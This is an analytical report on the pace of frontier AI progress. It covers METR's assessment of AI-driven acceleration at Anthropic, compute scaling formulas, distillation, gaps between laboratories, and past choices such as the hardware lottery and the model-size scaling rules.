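Anthropic's training compute was already growing before the speed-up, so steady growth cannot explain it. If each tripling of compute adds 10 points, a company that triples its compute every year gains 10 points a year. To gain 20, it would have to increase compute ninefold each year. METR had Anthropic's compute figures for many areas of training and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. The public version leaves out much of the evidence, so outsiders have to trust METR's conclusion.

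After METR ruled out compute, the main remaining explanations were more staff, better human ideas and help from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, Anthropic's pace would be about 1.2 without AI. METR calls this guess very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The interviews suggest how AI might have helped. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try many more ideas. AI still mostly assisted human researchers, though there were early signs of models contributing on their own. But another researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and a third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted and labelled only as a non-AI factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus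 on the matter.

Staff also estimated their own productivity in informal polls on the messaging service Slack. In October, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In April, their average estimate for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was fourfold. Such figures are hard to convert into a pace of progress. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that earlier model, Anthropic thought productivity would have to rise roughly ten times further before overall progress doubled, whereas Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain would already make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

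If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a 12-fold productivity gain implies 1.6 times the pace of progress under Anthropic's conversion and 2.7 times under Greenblatt's. Both are within the range that wouldn't surprise METR, so the polls are compatible with its conclusion but do little to narrow it down.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in a private version that the true figure might be above 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*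 (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### One jump or a steeper slope?

The main dispute about the trend concerns Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. By Anthropic's figures, it was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend line, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic announced nine days later, was only 1 point above the line. This looks like a jump by one unusually large model, with the trend otherwise unchanged.

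A faster rate of progress could have given Mythos almost the same score as a one-time jump. If progress had sped up from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025, a model would have been 7 points above the old trend by April 2026, the same as after a single 7-point jump that month. By October 2026, the faster rate would put a model 14 points above the old trend, while a single jump would still leave it 7 points above. Models 2, 3 and 4 help distinguish the two explanations because Anthropic trained them in the months when this difference was growing.

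The choice of dividing date also matters when there are few later models. Anthropic's early estimate for Mythos was a 1.86-fold speed-up if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If it began with Opus 4.6 in February, the estimate was 4.28-fold, because the same jump was measured over a much shorter period. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports both figures and calls the jump a probable outlier.

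Even the size of the jump is uncertain. Anthropic may tune its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones, which would raise Mythos's score on Anthropic's scale. The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the score to Epoch AI's public scale, and the jump looked less impressive. But *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that this conversion may contain errors, since the converted score for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match the public one.

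thezvi concedes that the public models alone allow for a jump at Mythos followed by the old slope, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Before METR's assessment, Anthropic's published estimate of the speed-up was 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, as explained in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That is evidence against a jump on its own. If progress had returned to the old slope after Mythos, each new model should have pulled the estimate down. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, though, so it favours a steeper slope without settling the matter.

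There may have been both a jump and a steeper slope. METR's own trend lines do not allow for a jump, so dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from Mythos, raised the multiple to 1.69. dprkay also found that recent Opus models were improving faster than Mythos models, perhaps because Anthropic could use Mythos to train them. Such catching up has to end once the smaller Opus models match Mythos. The fits rely on a handful of points with wide error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that the apparent bends could be noise.

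The slope may have steepened for a reason other than AI assistance. A post in the blogger's thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, responding to METR's assessment, points out that OpenAI drove most of the industry's speed-up in 2024. Anthropic's models showed a change of similar size only in late 2025, and it is visible in Epoch AI's public index without any internal models. Anthropic may therefore have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

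This would help explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR adds other developers' models, since those had sped up earlier. It is also consistent with METR's view that non-AI causes were important in late 2025. It has more difficulty explaining any further increase during 2026, because a method that arrives late should steepen the slope once, whereas help from ever better models could steepen it repeatedly. dprkay thinks the speed-up was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently, but the public data are too sparse to confirm that.

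### What each reading implies for a forecast

For each reading, the table shows the predicted gain, in points on Anthropic's scale, over the company's best internal model as of October 2026. It uses 15.3 points a year as the old rate.

| Reading | Gain by October 2027 | Gain by October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old slope | 15 | 31 |
| A jump and a slope 1.63 times as steep | 25 | 50 |
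| A slope 1.9 times as steep, with no jump | 29 | 58 |

If there was only a jump, progress stays a constant amount above its old path, so a forecaster should raise the starting level and keep the old rate. If the slope became steeper, progress keeps moving away from the old path, and a forecast at the old rate gets worse every year. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a first-year gain of 20 to 46 points, and that range is wider than the difference between the three readings.

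A forecaster who believes in a single jump also has to decide whether to expect another. If Anthropic made a jump of 6 points every five months, its average progress would be about as fast as on the steeper line, so jumps that frequent would amount to a steeper slope for most practical purposes. A jump caused by a one-off increase in model size would be less likely to repeat, because each new jump would need another unusually large increase.

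The cause of a steeper slope also affects the forecast. If Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI's methods, it could continue at its new rate without the whole industry speeding up again. If AI assistance is the cause, even the steeper line may underestimate future progress, because better models could speed up work on their successors. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

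All these forecasts are for internal models, so predicting what customers will be able to use also requires a guess about the delay before release. At 29 points a year, a model held back for three months is about 7 points behind the company's newest work when it comes out. At the old rate, it would have been about 4 points behind.

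## What keeps progress steady and laboratories close together?

Progress has been steady mainly because laboratories multiply their compute by a similar factor every year, and each increase brings a similar gain. This also keeps laboratories close together, because having far more compute than its rivals gives a laboratory only a modest lead. Ideas also spread between laboratories within months. But the steadiness depends on spending that can't grow at its present rate for long, and laboratories that copy one another would stay close even if one of them had found their shared path by accident.

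### Why multiplying compute gives a straight line

Ho and colleagues link compute to capability with a short formula:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 unit of compute to 5 adds as much capability as going from 5 to 25. A company that multiplies its compute by five every year therefore gains the same amount of capability each year. If it instead started with 1 unit and added 4 each year, its gain in the second year would be just over a third of its gain in the first, and its gain in the third year would be less than a quarter of the first.

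To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models that Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes. Converted to today's index points, their average is about 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Compute growing fivefold a year would therefore add 6.4 points annually, and they attribute about 7 more to better methods. The total of 13.5 is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures, but this doesn't confirm the formula, because they calculated the figure for methods as the gain left over after subtracting compute's share. The split is also uncertain, because a tenfold increase in compute added between 7 and 11 points depending on which generation of Meta's models they used.

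The fivefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6), or about 10,000-fold in total. For AI models more broadly, it estimates that compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, so compute was growing steadily long before the current capability trend began.

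The formula explains why progress can follow a straight trend, but not why the trend became steeper in 2024. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020, so the change probably came from better methods, or methods that got more out of each unit of compute. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute companies would buy could still have missed the change.

### If compute growth halves

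If the growth rate halves, compute grows about 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, and doubles every ten months instead of every five. The table applies the estimates above to this case and gives the results in index points a year.

| Growth in compute | Gain from compute | Total if methods improve as before | Total if methods slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6.4 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
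| 2.2-fold | 3.2 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| None | 0 | 7.1 | 0 |

The last two columns rest on different assumptions about where better methods come from. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that researchers find them through experiments, that experiments need compute, and that improvements become harder to find as methods get better. Under these assumptions, methods can improve at a constant percentage rate only if the compute for experiments also grows at a constant percentage rate. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress both by limiting the size of training runs and by limiting the number of experiments.

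In their model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the horizon's growth. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen. If researchers' work also matters, and OpenAI keeps hiring at its usual rate of about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth rate by about 45 percent instead of 50.

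Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this, the claim that multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies the horizon by the same factor. They used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, and 95 percent after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. They estimate that ten times the compute gives about 2.8 times the horizon if methods stay the same. However, the largest models fell slightly below the line, and Whitfill and colleagues concede that two families are not decisive evidence.

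They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending plans as of 2025, which implied slower growth in compute from about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halves three years from now, a milestone that was four years away takes five years, while one that was eight years away takes thirteen.

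These dates start from a slower trend than METR has measured since. The proportional rule also fits 2024 poorly, because the horizon's growth sped up that year without a matching change in the growth of training compute. And the model assumes that researchers, whether human or AI, can't make up for a lack of compute. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth somewhat, with more investment in methods making up part of the loss. That would put the outcome between the last two columns of the table.

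### How long compute can keep growing

Growth in training compute could realistically slow to half its present rate, because most of it comes from increased spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year, which together give roughly fivefold growth. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's spending kept growing at that rate for two more years, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion. The whole industry's investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

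The largest companies can outgrow chip production for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2025. If two companies with a combined share of 20 percent quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. After that, they can barely grow faster than the world's supply. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, which is close to the halved rate in the table. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stall at that point, since companies would keep their existing chips and could still improve their methods.

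Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Frontier models would reach that limit around 2027. Annual growth in training compute would then drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless companies added chips faster.

But some earlier warnings of a slowdown came too soon. In an older report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that increasing a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised its pass rate on programming tasks from about 65 to 75 percent, and that even a trillion-dollar budget would bring it to only 90 percent. It saw early signs that these poor returns were discouraging developers from building larger models. Record pass rates were already higher than these estimates because people had found better ways to use existing models, and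 training compute kept growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up their growth in compute for reinforcement learning for only one or two years. The index of released models was still on its trend line in June 2026. If one source of progress runs out, companies may be able to get more from another.

### When improvements average out

Frontier models improve through many separate changes to data, training methods and software. If the changes are independent, larger gains than expected tend to offset smaller ones. Suppose a year's 14 points are expected to come from 100 changes worth 0.14 points each, and each change typically misses its expected gain by 0.14 points. The year's total would typically be off by 1.4 points. If the same 14 points were expected from four big changes with the same relative uncertainty, the total would typically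 be off by 7 points.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, relies on the related assumption that general capability won't make large sudden jumps while compute and research effort increase gradually. It still allows for progress to accelerate, because the inputs could start growing faster. Averaging can therefore explain why models stay close to a trend line, but a forecaster can't use it to predict how steep the line will be next year.

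Averaging also fails when one change is much bigger than the rest, or when many changes have the same cause. Both happened with reasoning models. o1 alone put OpenAI ahead of other companies by about six months of progress at the current rate, and the same method then raised the scores of all the leading laboratories.

### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of its first two reasoning models, in September 2024. The table uses scores from the September 2026 version of Epoch AI's index to show how quickly other laboratories followed.

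| Model | Company | Release date | Days after o1-preview | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January version) | Google | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 136.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.8 |
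| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 200 | 144.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 28 April 2025 | 228 | 139.6 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, passed o1-preview with R1 just over four months after o1-preview's release, although OpenAI had released the stronger o1 by then. DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier model V3, which scored 133.1, so training it to reason added almost 7 points. R1 also seems to have needed much less compute than o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10^24 calculations for R1 and, much more speculatively, ten times as many for o1.

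Ideas can reach a rival through published papers, researchers who change jobs, or gossip. A rival can also work backwards from what a company has made public. Even a bare announcement helps, because rivals then know the result is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design took less than seven months to build a program that scored 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

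We can't tell from the release dates whether the other laboratories copied OpenAI or were already working on the same idea. A training run takes perhaps three months, so a company could have had a model ready by early 2025 whether it started the day after o1-preview came out or long before. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic probably already had most of what it needed, but it might not have tried this approach without seeing o1. Even so, Anthropic's trend became clearly steeper only in late 2025.

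### What distillation can do

A more direct way to copy is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It can work with fairly little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to teach reasoning to smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 73 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 80 percent for R1. The version with 1.5 billion scored only 29 percent.

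Some AI companies say their rivals distil their models without permission. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. Google has made similar complaints, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one actor sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it works.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company match a frontier model with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere. A model probably still needs reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings.

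A laboratory that copies the leader tends to stay a constant time behind it. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, and a follower gains only by copying, which closes 15 percent of the gap each month. The gap settles at about 8 points, a delay of between six and seven months, because at that distance the follower improves as fast as the leader. If the leader then doubled its pace, the gap would grow to about 16 points, but the delay would stay the same. Copying stops working if the leader doesn't release its best models, since the follower then has nothing new to copy.

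### How far apart the laboratories are

Leads have become shorter since GPT-4, which led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. By mid-August 2026, the best released models from eight companies were within 7.3 points of each other. The last column of the table shows each model's lag, which is the time between its release and the first time a record-setting model scored at least as high.

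| Company | Best released model | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | Set the record |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.7 | Set the record |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July) | 157.3 | 4 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 157.1 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (August) | 156.4 | 5 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (August) | 156.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 6 months |
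| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 155.2 | 6 months |

Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points, so the order of the last six means little. Google's position partly reflects timing, because its best model then came from its smaller, cheaper Flash line. In November, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI still held the top two places, according to Epoch AI.

Diminishing returns help explain why the companies are so close. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth 9 points, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about eight months behind, and one with 40 percent would be only about three months behind. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's cloud computing bill was just over 40 percent of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic still took the record in June 2026.

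The Chinese companies Zhipu AI and MiniMax are a harder test of the formula. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two combined. Their best models of June 2026 were about seven and ten months behind the record, roughly as the formula predicts. The agreement may be partly luck, since the formula ignores both the help they could get from distillation and the experiments they couldn't afford. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models in general have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

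Closed models are also often compared with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points and a delay of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up once its score was no longer clearly lower than the closed model's. The delay was six months if the open model had to score higher.

Estimates of the delay differ on other tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses another combined index and finds a recent delay of only 2 to 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, which developers can't see in advance. This suggests that open models seem closer partly because they are tuned for public tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of 6 to 7 months on hacking ability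 as of October 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4 to 7 months.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A company that is six months behind today could take a year to reach that level if it loses access to chips or to the models it was learning from.

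### Would someone else have found it?

The leading companies are close enough that the record doesn't depend on any one of them for long. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records on Epoch AI's reasoning line. Without its models, the record would have been up to 7.5 points lower in the winter of 2024–25 and almost 6 points lower in the spring of 2026. It would still have reached 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

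This calculation removes OpenAI's models but not its influence. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic released their reasoning models after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. Without OpenAI, they might have found the approach a month later, or several years later, or put their effort into something else.

Laboratories that copy each other will end up close together even if one of them found the path by chance. Suppose ten laboratories can choose between two equally promising training methods. If each decides by tossing a coin, all ten will choose the same method only about one time in 500. If nine of them wait to see what works for the first and then copy it, all ten will use the same method every time. Their models will then be similar, and the method will look inevitable even though a single coin toss decided it.

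Multiple discovery would be better evidence. It occurs when several groups find the same thing at about the same time without knowing of each other's work. Showing this for reasoning models would require dated records of what the other laboratories were trying before September 2024. But the laboratories used similar chips, read the same papers and built on the Transformer, Google's model design. Independent discoveries in 2024 would therefore suggest that reasoning models were likely to appear soon given the state of the field at the time, but not that the field had to reach that state.

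How much this matters for a forecast depends on how long the discovery would have taken without OpenAI. Epoch AI's two trend lines give a rough estimate of the effect of a delay. If reasoning models had arrived a year later, progress would have continued at about 6 points a year instead of 14, and the record would have ended up about 8 points lower. It would then have stayed about seven months behind, unless companies had used the compute they built up in the meantime to catch up. A one-month delay would have lowered the record by less than a point, too little to notice. Rivals reproduced o1 quickly, which makes a short delay more plausible, but a long one remains possible because they all had OpenAI's example to follow.

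## Which earlier choices still shape what AI can do?

Chips first made for video games still influence how companies design AI models, whereas a mistaken rule about model size stopped doing so after about two years. More recently, companies chose to train models on tasks that a computer can check and to spend heavily on data centres, and both choices are still in effect. The four choices differ in what keeps them in place and how easily a company could choose differently next time.

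### Chips made for video games

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the chips and software researchers already have, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network, the type of program behind all frontier models. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Graphics chips can do many simple multiplications at once. In the 2000s researchers began using them for neural networks, a purpose their makers had not intended. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

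The transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, suits graphics chips very well. Many earlier language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which reads a text in order and carries a summary forward from word to word, so each step can't start until the previous one finishes. A transformer uses attention to compare all the words with one another, and a graphics chip can do these comparisons in parallel. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how a design that trains efficiently on available chips attracts better tools, more benchmarks and more investment, which make it more attractive still. This does not show that the neglected designs were better.

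Hooker also suggests that existing hardware may have held back capsule networks, a design for recognising images. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips. Chip makers had little reason to help, because in 2020 a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and paid off only if it stayed in use for more than three years. They therefore designed chips for models that already had customers. Capsule networks might have disappointed even on suitable hardware, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out how an idea would have done on different hardware.

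### Other chips and other designs

Companies can now train frontier models without graphics chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls graphics chips the default but lists Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as credible alternatives. This is weak evidence against a hardware lottery, because Google designed the TPU to speed up the same multiplications that graphics chips do. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026) finds that four chip makers' designs grew more alike over 15 years. That could mean one design is best, or that all four makers wanted the same customers.

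Experiments with other model designs are more informative. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with modern recurrent layers. The hybrid, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), matched the original's score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, with 49 percent fewer tokens. Because the two models train at about the same speed, it also needed about half the compute. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so this saving equals about five months of growth. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team also changed the model's dimensions and some training settings. The hybrid also did slightly worse on a few tests.

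A fully recurrent design can also compete. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, in 672 training runs. The xLSTM models predicted text better at every compute budget tested. But the team includes xLSTM's developers, and their largest run used about a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1.

In both cases, the designers had changed the recurrent layers so that chips could process many words at once during training. They made the transformer's rivals competitive by adapting them to the same chips, much as typewriter makers adapted their machines to typists' habits. So AI still depends on one kind of chip, but it is becoming less dependent on the pure transformer.

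Immature software slows the move from transformers to hybrid models. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* explains that programmers have spent much less time on the tools for running hybrids. The Olmo team had to turn off some optimisations to get reliable results, and the hybrid then needed more compute for reinforcement learning than the ordinary transformer did. The team's existing recipe for the later stages of training also worked less well on the hybrid, improving its knowledge but harming its extended reasoning. Interconnects expected fixing the tools to take another three to six months, a short delay compared with the decades that neural networks went without suitable chips.

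Several companies have switched anyway. Alibaba, Moonshot, Nvidia and IBM have all released hybrid models, and *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) describes such models as increasingly common. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full details of their designs. Interconnects estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of their leading models uses recurrent layers, but calls this a total guess.

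### The rule that made models too big

A company with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how choices such as model size and the amount of training text affect a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. It found that larger models learn more from each token, and recommended training very large models and stopping their training early. Under its rule, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power of 0.73, and the number of tokens as compute to the power of 0.27, so a company with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text.

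Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that, as compute increases, model size and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a company should increase each about 3.2-fold.

The table applies both rules to a company that starts with a well-balanced model and then gets 1,000 times as much compute. The losses come from a formula in Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a re-analysis of the 2022 data:

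loss = 1.82 + 482 / parameters^0.348 + 2,085 / tokens^0.366

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 2.53 |
| 2020 rule | 155 billion | 129 billion | 0.8 | 2.06 |
| 2022 rule | 32 billion | 632 billion | 20 | 2.03 |

The small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, because no model can get below 1.82 on this formula and improvements near that limit take a lot of compute. A balanced model could reach a loss of 2.06 with about 43 percent of the compute.

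Real companies made a similar mistake. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Google DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters on only 270 billion. Developers could usually afford to train a model of this size only once, so they relied on the published rule and GPT-3's example instead of testing the balance between parameters and tokens themselves.

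The error came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. During training, a program adjusts a model's parameters in steps that shrink on a schedule. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how much text it would be trained on. This made short runs look worse than they could have been and distorted the comparison between size and data. Most of the earlier models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters, so the team couldn't see how the balance between size and data changed in larger models.

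Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, compared with 60 percent for Gopher. Forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023, more than a year later, to score 63.4 percent. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run because it was smaller.

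The new rule also had an error. Two of the three methods behind it implied about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third implied about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a program that had stopped too early, and their corrected version of the third method also gives about 20. This time the mistake did little harm, because Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla at the lower ratio.

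The 2020 rule was easy to abandon because each large model is trained from scratch. No customer owned equipment that needed oversized models, and a developer could change the balance in the next run. Following the rule still wasted compute. If the correct balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.3, as in the table, the mistake set a developer back by about six months of growth in compute.

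Today's models follow neither rule. Companies deliberately train small models on far more text than the 2022 rule recommends because a smaller model costs less every time a customer uses it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models used roughly 400 tokens per parameter, about 20 times the recommended amount. The original mistake no longer determines the balance between model size and training data, but the new practice could have lasting effects of its own. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text. That is enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, but only 750 billion parameters at 400.

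### Two changes account for most of the measured gains

The arrival of the transformer and the correction of the 2020 rule may also explain most of the progress in training methods between 2012 and 2023. Earlier research estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient over that period. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

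The researchers first removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements and the switch from the LSTM made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. That left most of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain unexplained.

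The team then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The other improvements they tested helped about equally at every size. Extending these results to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The last column shows each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale, because the gains multiply.

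| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The 352 figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The 3.7 figure assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule exactly, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the older estimate of 22,000. Better data and many small improvements could account for the gap, or the older estimate could be too high. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models were released.

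If the result is roughly right, efficiency could have improved smoothly for years without a steady supply of new ideas. If a company had switched to the transformer in 2017 and then kept buying more compute, its efficiency advantage over the LSTM would have grown every year. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured improvement depends heavily on the choice of comparison. For a series of ever larger transformers that activate only some of their parameters for each token, efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM. When measured against ordinary transformers, it stays constant at twice their level.

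This makes steady progress more dependent on compute and a few discoveries. If compute stops growing, the gain from existing methods stops growing too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that even a sudden leap in algorithm quality would have its full effect only once developers had enough compute to use it. A team may also drop a method that helps only at large scale because it shows no benefit on a small model.

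### Tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt a model makes. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, and in programming it can run the code against tests. Scoring a million attempts this way would cost $1,000 at a tenth of a cent per check. If an expert spent half an hour on each attempt at $100 an hour, it would cost $50 million.

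This difference helps explain why companies chose to focus on mathematics and programming, where Epoch AI found the 2024 speed-up. However, the WeirdML result suggests that tasks also have to resemble those in training.

Once a company has chosen to train its models on code, it has several reasons to continue. It can reuse the tests and software it built for one model to train the next. Successful solutions become training examples for later models. Revenue from programmers can pay for more training on code.

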